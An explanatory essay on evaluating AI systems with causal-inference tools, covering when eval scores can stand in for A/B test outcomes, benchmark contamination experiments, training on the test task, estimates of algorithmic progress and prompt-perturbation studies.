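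Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why a surrogate can predict patients' outcomes even when a treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't predict its effect on the outcome. The treatment may affect the outcome through a route other than the surrogate, such as toxicity. Confounders may cause the correlation, since low-risk patients tend to do well on both measures. Doctors may also treat patients with poor early results more aggressively, which can give a worse initial treatment the same survival as a better one. Software teams do something similar when they review code more carefully after it fails a test.

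The difference can be large, as in breast cancer. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no cancer left after pre-surgery treatment had a 56% lower rate of later relapse, progression or death than the other patients. But across the trials, a treatment's effect on the early response explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later events (95% interval 0% to 25%). In 8 trials of post-surgery treatments, effects on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival (67% to 100%), after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. Trial-level surrogacy is this relation between treatment effects across trials, and researchers need many trials to measure it.

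### From clinical trials to product changes

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this idea to companies that build products on language models. Such a company constantly makes changes, for example to the prompt or the underlying model. It can test a change before full release with an A/B test, an experiment that gives some randomly chosen users the new version and others the old one. It can also run an eval, here meaning a benchmark for its own product, and release the change without an A/B test if the score rises enough. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when skipping the A/B test is safe.

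The main example is a customer-support agent. The eval judges whether the agent's replies to a sample of tickets resolve them correctly. The outcome is whether customers' problems really are resolved, without a handover to a human or another contact within seven days. Four kinds of validity are relevant:

| Level | Unit | Question for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One reply | Does the eval's verdict agree with a human's? |
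| Cross-system | One model | Do people also prefer the models that score higher? |
| Unit | One customer | If we know how a customer's reply scored, does it still matter which version wrote it? |
| Trial | One change | Do changes that raise the score more also raise the resolution rate more? |

Developers usually check the output and cross-system levels. The benchmark correlations in the previous section are also cross-system evidence. A decision to release a change depends on the trial level, where each change is analogous to a clinical trial.

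Prentice's criterion applies at the unit level, and Schultzberg proves that it neither implies trial-level surrogacy nor follows from it. To see why it doesn't imply trial-level surrogacy, suppose every change raises the reply score by 1 or 2 points and affects customers only through that score. Prentice's criterion then holds exactly within each change. But suppose also that higher-scoring replies help customers in half of the changes and annoy them in the other half, and that the total effect on the outcome is always +1 or −1, however much the score rises. A change that raises the score by 2 points is then just as likely to do harm as one that raises it by 1.

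Trial-level surrogacy can be perfect even when Prentice's criterion fails. Suppose each change improves replies by some amount and raises the outcome by the same amount, while the score measures the quality of each reply with random error. Each change then has the same average effect on the score as on the outcome, so trial-level surrogacy is perfect. But because the score is only a rough measure of quality, when two customers' replies have the same score, the one who got the improved version can still expect a better result, which violates Prentice's criterion.

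A company usually can't check whether eval scores correlate with outcomes for individual customers. Its eval grades replies to stored tickets, while its A/B test measures live customers, so no customer has both a score and an outcome.

### Why the unit has to be the change

Companies disagree on how well evals predict A/B test results. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation between offline scores and online results at the bank Nubank. In an A/B test, an agent developed with evals raised a customer-satisfaction measure by 37 percentage points over earlier versions. It also raised the share of customers who needed no human by 29 points.

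Microsoft's results were more mixed for a model that suggests code edits as developers type. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the new model beat its predecessor on all three parts of a code-completion benchmark, scoring 82.3% against 75.9% on completing several lines, for example. In an A/B test, however, developers with the new model dismissed 12% more suggestions, and 13% fewer characters of accepted code remained after 30 seconds. The benchmark isn't clearly at fault, because the old system in the A/B test also included a separate completion model that the benchmark comparison left out.

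Microsoft then tested the same model together with changes to the editor software that displays the suggestions. This time, dismissals were 10% lower than under the old system, although the result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of metrics tested. The A/B tests measured the combined effect of the model and the editor software, but the benchmarks scored only the model. Its scores were therefore the same in both experiments and could not have predicted the difference in results.

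Treating models as the unit can also produce a strong correlation when the eval and the outcome are unrelated among similar changes. Schultzberg gives an example with two equally common kinds of change. One kind has an average effect of −3 on both the eval and the outcome, and the other has an average effect of +3 on both. Within each kind, the two effects are unrelated and each has variance 1. If an analyst pools the two kinds, each measure has variance 1 + 9 = 10 and their covariance is 9, so R² = 81/100 = 0.81. The eval is very good for telling the two kinds apart, but useless for choosing between two changes of the same kind.

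Comparisons across whole models are an extreme case of such pooling. A benchmark that separates a model from its much weaker predecessor of three years ago may not help a developer choose between two prompts for the same model. Schultzberg also simulated a more realistic mixture, in which the eval works well for prompt changes (R² of 0.72) and hardly at all for model swaps (0.02). The pooled R² is 0.27. A release rule fitted to the pooled data was set to limit the risk of a change that fails to help to 5%. It approved 9.8% of the model swaps, and 10.6% of those failed to help. A company should therefore decide which changes to pool before it looks at the results.

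### Noise makes a good eval look bad

An eval has a limited number of tasks and an A/B test has a limited number of users, so the effects measured by both contain sampling noise. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the eval score have a variance of 4 squared percentage points across changes, and noise adds 1. The reliability of the measured eval effects, meaning the share of their variance that comes from true effects, is 4/5 = 0.8. The true effects on the resolution rate have a variance of 0.09 and noise in the A/B tests adds another 0.09, so the reliability of the measured effects is 0.5.

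Independent noise raises both variances but leaves the covariance alone. If the true R² is 0.6, the squared covariance is 0.6 × 4 × 0.09 = 0.216. The measured effects then have

R² = 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

which is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6. A team that sees 0.24 might throw away a useful eval when the real problem is that its A/B tests are small.

Since statistical software reports the size of the noise, the team can subtract it from each variance, which gives 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6 again. Schultzberg simulated companies with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. The uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, and the corrected one too high by 0.03. The corrected estimate still had a typical error of 0.17, so an individual company could be well off the mark. (A second benchmark can sometimes correct for measurement error too, by serving as an instrument.)

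The subtraction works only if errors in the eval are unrelated to errors in the A/B test. If a company grades the same customer sessions in which it measures resolution, an unusually easy set of sessions will raise both numbers. In another simulation, where the errors correlated at 0.5, the corrected R² averaged 0.98, although the true value was 0.6.

A company's records may also leave out changes that failed an earlier check. At Nubank, only versions with stable or better offline scores go on to an A/B test, so there are no online results for the others. Such a filter can weaken the correlation by narrowing the range of scores, but it can also inflate the corrected estimate, because the variance left after filtering can be smaller than the noise that the correction subtracts. In Schultzberg's example, the estimated R² is 1 when the true value is 0.6. The correlation that Gupta and colleagues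 report may still hold, but this kind of selection is a reason for other companies to be careful about relying on it.

Many evals use a language model as the judge, which can introduce an error that more data won't remove. If the judge's error rates are the same for the old and new versions, they only shrink the measured effect, but different error rates can reverse it. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good replies and fails 95% of bad ones, and a change raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. If the judge passes only 87% of good replies in the new version's style, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 percentage points even though the replies improved. More tickets would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer. It can detect the problem by having people grade a sample of replies from both versions.

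### The ship, test or kill rule

Suppose a company has estimated from its past changes how effects on an eval relate to effects on the real-world outcome. It can then use Schultzberg's rule to decide whether to release, abandon or A/B test each new change. Under this rule, the company releases a change only if the probability that it fails to improve the outcome is at most α, abandons it only if the probability that it improves the outcome is at most α, and runs an A/B test in all other cases.

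To calculate these probabilities, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution. Let μₛ and μᵧ be the average effects on the eval and the outcome, Vₛ and Vᵧ their variances, and c their covariance. The new change has a measured eval gain x, with noise variance σ², so measured gains have a total variance of A = Vₛ + σ². By the standard formulas for the normal distribution, the change's effect on the outcome, given x, has mean m(x) and variance v:

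m(x) = μᵧ + (c/A)(x − μₛ)

v = Vᵧ − c²/A

The probability that the effect is zero or negative is Φ(−m(x)/√v), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is at most 5% when the predicted effect m(x) is at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero.

In the support-agent example, the average change raises the eval score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05 points. The eval's noise variance is 1, so A = 5. The covariance is √0.216 ≈ 0.465, which gives a slope of 0.465/5 ≈ 0.093. The remaining variance is v = 0.09 − 0.216/5 = 0.0468, and its square root is about 0.216. To ship a change without an A/B test, the company needs a predicted effect of at least 1.645 × 0.216 ≈ 0.356 points. Solving 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5) = 0.356 gives x ≈ 3.79, so the eval score must rise by about 3.8 points or more. The same calculation shows that the company can reject a change without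 a test if the score falls by about 3.9 points or more.

Few changes are that clear. Even with a true R² of 0.6, the company would ship 7.1% of its changes and kill 2.5%, and it would still have to test about 90% of them. A stronger relation or a higher tolerance for risk reduces the need for testing:

| True R² | Gain needed at 5% risk | Changes shipped | Gain needed at 10% risk | Changes shipped |
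|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.28 points | 0.5% | 4.84 points | 2.6% |
| 0.6 | 3.79 points | 7.1% | 2.94 points | 13.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.35 points | 20.3% | 1.85 points | 27.3% |

These thresholds assume that the company knows the true averages and variances. In Schultzberg's simulations of companies that estimated them from 100 past changes, the share of shipped changes that were unhelpful averaged 3.3%, below the 5% limit. But the share exceeded the limit for 20% of these companies, and for 6% of those with 400 past changes. The rule also limits only how often shipped changes fail to help, so a slight drop in the resolution rate counts the same as a disastrous one. A company that fears large losses would also need to limit their size.

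Schultzberg tried the method on the Upworthy Research Archive, which holds experiments where a news website showed different headlines for the same article. Removing tests with faulty randomisation or too few views left 183 headline changes. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. At a 10% risk, a headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip an A/B test, so all 183 changes needed one under the rule.

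That was the right decision for this eval, but it is weak evidence about evals in general. The judge rated clarity, but readers may click on a headline because it withholds something. An eval designed to predict clicks might have done better.

### Acting on the eval hides later changes

Once a company starts using the rule, it no longer learns what happens to the changes it ships without a test. At a 10% risk, the support-agent company runs A/B tests only on changes with measured gains between about −3.0 and +2.9 points. If large gains on the eval stop leading to better service, these tests may look the same as before. Schultzberg proves that the data from the tested changes are consistent with any failure rate from 0% to 100% among the changes shipped without a test. This is the same identification problem as in the software-teams example, but here the company created it by using its forecast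 to decide which changes to test.

Goodhart's law is a reason to expect trouble among changes with large measured gains, since changes that exploit the eval tend to have them. Schultzberg simulated a company whose eval works well for six periods. From the seventh period on, increases in the true eval effect beyond 2 points lower the outcome. The company considers 150 changes per period and still ships about 19 of them untested. Of those, 31% now fail to help, although the rule is meant to keep that share to at most 10%. A statistical alarm that monitored only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of simulated runs.

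The remedy is to still run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship. When the simulated company audited 40% of these changes, its alarm detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four periods. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 per run to 23. The audit has to be random because a team that picks which changes to check may pick the ones it already doubts. The audit doesn't have to delay a release, since the company can give most users the new version and keep a small group on the old one.

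Audits would also let a company use the eval and the outcome together. In *Predictions as Surrogates*, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) predict the outcome for every case, measure the true outcome for a random sample, and use that sample to correct the predictions. In large samples, their estimates are at least as precise as estimates from the true outcomes alone, even if the predictions are poor.

### What if the next model is a new kind of model?

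All these calculations assume that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. Random audits can reveal that this assumption is wrong, but only after the company has released some of the changes.

Evidence from medicine gives good reason to doubt that a benchmark will keep predicting a real-world outcome. In 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on time to disease progression predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly, with a trial-level R² of 0.98. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues connect the drop to the growing number of effective treatments that patients could receive after progression. They also warn that a surrogate established with older drugs may fail for a drug that works in a new way.

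A benchmark's failure to stand in for an outcome may also be specific to one setting. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result from patients who had had a heart attack to people with quite different heart diseases. Similarly, a company that finds its eval doesn't predict the effects of swapping models can't conclude that it won't predict the effects of changing prompts.

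A new kind of AI model may resemble a drug that works by a new mechanism and can be toxic in ways the surrogate misses. The relation between loss and capability changed when developers turned to reinforcement learning, and the relation between an eval and its outcome could change for similar reasons. Suppose a company has tested 200 changes to a chatbot that answers in one step, and then replaces it with an agent that can issue refunds. The agent can cause harm in ways the chatbot couldn't, and the eval may miss them.

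A company can test part of the assumption by fitting the relation separately for each kind of change and checking whether the slopes agree, or by predicting the outcomes of past changes that it left out of the fit. These checks may still miss a hidden mixture. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of the changes had a weaker relation to the outcome, and the records didn't show which ones. The estimate of R² was about right, but 26% of the shipped changes failed to help, when the limit was supposed to be 10%.

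Checks on old data can't show how well an eval will predict real-world outcomes for a system unlike any in the records. It makes sense to treat a new kind of system as a separate class and A/B test its changes until enough results have accumulated. That may be practical for a support agent with millions of users, but it isn't for dangerous capabilities, because nobody would release a series of models to random groups of people to see whether attacks increase. Developers can run trials with human users under controlled conditions, but the results are also surrogates for real attacks.

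### Which assumptions can conversations test?

Most hospitals and clinics don't have a long record of comparable changes either. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which AI systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. One was a widely used sepsis prediction program that missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong results in internal validation. A list of failures can't show how often benchmarks correctly predict performance in use, but it does give hospitals a reason to work out what to check before trusting one.

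*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) proposes sorting a benchmark's assumptions by the data needed to test them. Task assumptions are about whether the benchmark's conversations resemble real ones, so a hospital can test them with a sample of real conversations. Outcome assumptions are about what happens beyond the conversation, so testing them requires more than transcripts.

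| Assumption | Type | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients describe their symptoms as doctors would | Task | A sample of patients' own messages |
| A single message contains all the model needs | Task | Conversations with several turns |
| People act on the model's advice | Outcome | An experiment that records people's decisions |
| A convenient proxy, such as staff approval, tracks patients' health | Outcome | Existing research on the proxy, or a new trial |

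Raman and colleagues apply this to a study in which language models identified the right medical condition in 95% of cases when given complete descriptions written by doctors. Members of the public who used the models identified it in only 34% of cases, no better than people without a model. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with single messages written by patients lowered the models' accuracy to 83%, and using conversations with several turns lowered it to 64%. Raman and colleagues attribute the 31-point drop from 95% to 64% to task assumptions, and the remaining 30 points, from 64% to 34%, to outcome assumptions.

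The first 31 points are better supported than the other 30, which are the outcome share. Raman and colleagues obtained that share by subtraction, so it includes every other difference between the conversations they analysed and the trial. For example, if people in the trial left out more symptoms, part of the 30 points would belong to the task assumptions. The split between the two task assumptions also depends on which one the analyst relaxes first. Raman and colleagues present the figures as an illustration from a single study.

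The distinction is still useful, because a benchmark designer can fix only one side of it. A better benchmark could include patients' own messages and longer conversations, but it can't show whether patients will go to hospital when the model tells them to. Approval by professionals may not be enough either. In another study that Raman and colleagues discuss, health workers viewed notes written with a model's help more favourably but became no better at choosing which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

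Coding evaluations seem less representative of deployment than Raman and colleagues suggest. They contrast coding with healthcare and think coding evaluations are representative because developers can run them in a sandbox. Developers can use a sandbox to check whether a program passes its tests, but in Microsoft's A/B tests the outcome also depended on which suggestions developers wanted and how the editor displayed them.

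They recommend that a hospital first test the task assumptions, which may take only a small sample of conversations, and then run behavioural studies or trials to test the outcome assumptions that matter most. If patients nearly always follow the model's advice, the quality of that advice can stand in for the quality of their decisions. If they often ignore it, the hospital can measure their decisions directly, or add something like a reminder system so that patients follow the advice more closely.

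## What do experiments on training show?

Researchers can't separate capability from test preparation using scores alone, so some run experiments on training. They train two models identically except for one thing, such as whether the training data include the answers to a test, and compare the results.

Contamination is a model's exposure to benchmark material during training. Finding a test question in a model's training data shows contamination but not its effect on the score, since the model may have learned nothing from the question or may have been able to answer it anyway. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect by choosing which answers to include in each model's training data.

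### Leaking answers on purpose

Singh needed questions that no model could answer without a leak. Each question is a small programming task with one value missing. For example, a function must return the records whose value is at least some threshold, which could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. The task comes with an arbitrary key, and a private registry links that key to one of the four thresholds. Nothing in the task reveals which threshold is correct, so a model that hasn't seen the registry can only guess and will be right about 25% of the time.

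Before testing any model, Singh ran each program with all four values on hidden datasets. Singh kept a task only if one value gave the correct output every time and each of the other three failed on at least a quarter of the datasets, so every remaining task has exactly one right answer.

Singh used 2,048 tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Singh calls them families because each comes in three versions. Within each language, Singh put 512 families in group A and 512 in group B, balancing the types of program and the positions of the right answer between the groups. Singh then trained eight adapters, two for each model in each language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Adapter A learned the answers for group A, and adapter B learned those for group B. Each answer appeared 32 times in each of two formats, so an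 adapter saw 512 × 2 × 32 = 32,768 leaked examples. Both adapters also received the same general training material.

Every family therefore has one adapter that saw its answer and one that didn't. The estimand is

τ = average over families of (accuracy with the exposed adapter − accuracy with the unexposed adapter)

A family's difficulty can't bias this difference, because each family is included in both the exposed and the unexposed average. General differences between the adapters cancel too. If adapter A were 2 points better at everything, it would raise both averages by 1 point, the exposed one through group A and the unexposed one through group B.

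Singh tested two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, with each adapter and with none. Sampling 16 answers for every combination of model, adapter, family and version gave 589,824 answers in total. The effects below are in percentage points:

| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect (95% interval) | Effect when reworded | Effect when restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 (2.78 to 3.66) | 3.21 | 3.28 |
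| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 (5.71 to 8.68) | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 (9.85 to 11.47) | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 (2.97 to 5.56) | 4.09 | 4.51 |

If a model recalls a share k of the leaked answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + 0.25(1 − k). The smallest effect then corresponds to recalling about 4% of the answers, and the largest to about 14%. None of the gain reflects capability, since no skill helps with an arbitrary registry.

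The effects also survived when Singh reworded the tasks or renamed their tables and fields. The new versions kept the same key and answer, so a model that had linked the two didn't need to recognise the rest of the question.

The experiment is convincing evidence that a leak can raise a score, but it doesn't show how much a typical leak adds. Singh ran the adapters at only 28% to 44% of their full strength, and for Gemma on SQL used a high sampling temperature, which makes answers more random. Other settings would probably have given different effects. The leak also came after pretraining and in concentrated form, whereas a real leak is usually scattered through a huge amount of web text. And because the models had no prior information about these answers, their scores had a lot of room to rise, while a model that already gets 90% of a real benchmark right can gain at most 10 percentage points.

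Singh trained only one adapter for each group, model and language, so the intervals show how much the effect could vary with a different set of families, but not with another training run, in which the model might have memorised more or fewer answers. Singh also measured the effect of leaking 512 answers together, and leaking a single answer might have a different effect.

### How much leakage does it take?

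In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

Up to 10 copies barely changed the scores, but around 100 copies raised them close to their maximum. I estimate from the published sizes that 100 copies made up only about 2% of the largest model's training data.

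A much smaller dose affected the models' loss on the text of the solutions. With a single copy, almost all the models reached a lower loss than Schaeffer and colleagues' scaling law predicts for a clean model with unlimited compute. That prediction is an extrapolation from five small models. Still, one copy can have a large effect on loss and almost none on the score, so a claim about "the effect of contamination" has to specify which outcome it refers to.

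When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones. In LeakScale the gains survived rewording, but there the key remained as a cue, and the model had to recall only one value rather than reproduce a whole solution. Schaeffer and colleagues' clean models also solved almost no MATH problems, so they were probably too weak for the experiment to show whether reading the solutions can improve reasoning. Paraphrase audits look for a drop in scores after rewording in models whose training data are secret, and LeakScale suggests that these audits will miss some leaks.

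Later training can hide a leak. The effect of the copies weakened as the models trained on more fresh text. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, but raised it for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models were learning to generalise while forgetting the solutions they had memorised, and the forgetting had the larger effect. A developer who saw only the rising loss might conclude that fine-tuning had made the model worse at mathematics.

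Sampling temperature at test time also matters. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. When a model is reproducing a long memorized solution, sampling one word that differs from it can prevent the model from reproducing the rest.

### Giving every model the same preparation

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without leaking any of its contents, for example by training the model on other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

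Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not tuned as assistants. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Retraining all the models on the same data would have cost far too much, so the researchers instead fine-tuned each one on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

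The fine-tuning also changed how the model families ranked. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 family looked better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families showed nearly the same relationship between compute and score. The measured improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of what it had been before the fine-tuning.

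This doesn't yet show why the newer models had been ahead, because enough fine-tuning might level out many kinds of differences. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on task data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, and this lead disappeared when both groups were given the same further preparation. So training on the test task can produce a gap about as large as the one between the older and newer models.

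Results on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, suggest that it did produce the gap between newer and older models. Newer models had no significant lead when the evaluators checked which answer text a model assigned the highest probability. When the evaluators listed the same answers as options to choose from, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Better knowledge or leaked questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better mainly at multiple choice.

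Later work has supported the method but also shown how much the results depend on the preparation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. They call what they measure a model's potential, which is the right estimand for a company that will fine-tune the model it buys. A company that will use the model as it comes needs the ordinary score.

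Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that fine-tuning one model on 1,000 examples from different sources changed its accuracy on a mathematics test by over 16%. They propose a preparation that needs no training set. The model practises first on one question with a known answer, then on the test questions, where it is rewarded for giving the answer that most of its attempts produce.

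In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B tuned for reasoning beat the base model by 27 points on average. The gap almost vanished after Wang and Heckel's preparation, which is reinforcement learning on mathematics questions. They suggest that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task. I think this goes too far. Similar training produced some of the tuned versions, so the base model may have caught up because it has now had such training too, which wouldn't mean that the training adds no capability. Models that had learned from a stronger model's outputs kept their lead after the preparation.

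### Why do experiments find less algorithmic progress?

Algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues estimated it from observational data by fitting a regression to hundreds of language models. They concluded that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

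Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the same gains by experiment. They ran ablations, which remove or replace one component of a system and keep the rest. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training. For each ablation, they measured how much more compute a small model needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Together, the innovations they tested, including the move to the Transformer from an older network design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for innovations they couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, which is 290 times smaller than the gains they were trying to find.

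Part of the difficulty is that innovations interact. For example, two changes that both make training more stable may each help a lot alone but add little to each other. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 instead of 7.9. Multiplying the gains reported in the literature for each innovation therefore tends to overestimate the total.

Dependence on scale has the opposite effect and matters more here. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^−0.05 under an old algorithm and C^−0.06 under a new one, where C is compute relative to a small budget at which the two are equally good. To match the old algorithm at C, the new one needs only C^(5/6), so it reduces the compute needed by a factor of C^(1/6). That factor is 10 at a million times the small budget and 100 at a trillion times, even though the algorithms are the same.

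Gundlach and colleagues found that a Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating their curves to 2023 compute budgets gives a factor of 352 for an early Transformer. A better balance between model size and data multiplies this by 3.7. Smaller innovations bring the total to 3,360, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the observational estimate.

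This also changes how we should interpret the 22,000 figure. The compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew every year. In a regression that models progress as a steady gain over time, that growth will look like a stream of new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use one additional innovation. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers of the same size.

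Selection can also bias observational estimates. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) considers the case where the data don't fully record how good an algorithm is and developers choose their compute based on that quality. If developers with better algorithms also buy more compute, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use their better algorithms to save on compute, the regression overestimates it.

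Ablations can mislead depending on what researchers hold fixed. An optimiser may look bad because they kept settings that suit the one it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues mention that SGD, an older optimiser, long seemed unsuitable for Transformers, until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each type of network, but they concede that a more thorough search might have improved the LSTMs, which would reduce the measured gain from Transformers.

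Some estimates of "algorithmic progress" differ because they measure different quantities. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly gain at 16 to 60 times, compared with about 3 times in the study by Ho and colleagues. The MIRI study covers later years, includes training after pretraining, and measures the least compute any developer has needed to reach a capability level that others had already reached. A developer catching up can learn from the leader's published methods or train on the outputs of the leader's models, so the MIRI estimate can be right even if the leaders are not advancing that fast.

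Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, replied in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* that much of the gain may indeed come from better data and a few innovations that depend on scale. The two kinds of study therefore disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers. For a developer with a small, fixed budget, the ablations are the better guide, because the regression describes developers who kept increasing their budgets and can't show how much they would have gained if they had stopped.

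### From small models to frontier models

The factor of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves begin at about a millionth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues assume for 2023. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the factor. In an earlier abstract, Gundlach and colleagues reported a factor of 6,930, about twice as large.

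Cost is the main reason why the models are so small. Each training run counts as one observation, so sampling more answers from one model doesn't replace a second run. Schaeffer and colleagues say that training a separate model for each dose limited the size they could afford. They mention a cheaper design, which other researchers used for models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. It includes different parts of a test in the training data at different doses, so one model provides the whole curve. But the doses can affect each other, because what a model learns from problems it saw 100 times may help with those it saw once.

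Equal preparation relies on fine-tuning, which takes little compute compared with pretraining. But Zhang and colleagues still had to produce 1,464 fine-tuned models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Outsiders often can't fine-tune the leading commercial models.

Even a precise result may not carry over to a larger model. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, which suggests that very few copies might be enough to help a frontier model. But larger models also lost the advantage more easily when trained on additional fresh text, and frontier models are trained on a great deal of it. We can't tell from models of this size which effect would be larger. A frontier model can also solve many of the problems without having seen them, so a leak would raise its score less.

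An innovation can also look worthless in a small experiment but matter a lot at the frontier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. One small run would show only the doubling, so researchers need to test at several scales. They can fit a curve to the smaller models and check whether it predicts the largest one they can train. If that model used 100 times the compute of the others, a correct prediction is decent evidence about models with another 100 times more compute, but much weaker evidence about models with a million times more.

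## What can be learned by changing the test?

Experiments on training require control over how a model is trained, which outsiders rarely have, but anyone who can query a model can change the test instead. A perturbation is a controlled change to a test item, a prompt or the model's environment. It is an experiment in which the change is the treatment and the model's answer is the outcome.

The main difficulty with potential outcomes is that we usually see only one of them. In this experiment, an evaluator can see both by giving the same model each version of a question in a separate conversation, so that neither answer influences the other. By sampling enough answers to each version, the evaluator can estimate the edit's effect on that question almost exactly.

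The effect of an edit measures how much the wording changes a model's score, not how capable the model is. If an evaluator rewords a question and subtracts one score from the other, the ability θ in Jo and Wilson's equation cancels, leaving only the difference between the wording shifts. Suppose one model's score falls from 80% to 70% after rewording, while another model scores 40% on both versions. The second model is weaker even though its score didn't change. The first model may have memorised the original questions, the new wording may be less clear, or the model may be sensitive to any change. To estimate how much of the 80% was genuine, the evaluator has to assume how far the score would have fallen even without memorisation. Using the edit as an instrument requires further assumptions.

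### Changing a word changes more than its meaning

Many studies of bias in language models change one fact in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attribute any change in the answer to that fact. Yang, Levy and colleagues (*Compared to What?*, 2026) tested this approach on 919 medical exam cases with the model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer in 14.9% of cases. But paraphrasing a single sentence, with the gender left alone, changed it in 14.1%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

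Yang and colleagues explain that every such edit is a compound treatment. Replacing "male" with "female" changes both the prompt's meaning and its wording, and the model may respond to either. An evaluator can also make the swap in several ways, such as stating the gender outright or changing only the pronouns, and these may have different effects. Until someone specifies the edit, "the effect of gender" is therefore ill-defined in the same way as the effect of body mass index.

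Their remedy is to compare the targeted edit with a neutral one. For each prompt, they had a language model write a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text as the targeted edit, then tested whether the targeted edit changed the output more. Larger edits have larger effects, so comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would make the swap look harmless. On one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from changing 5% of the text to changing 60%.

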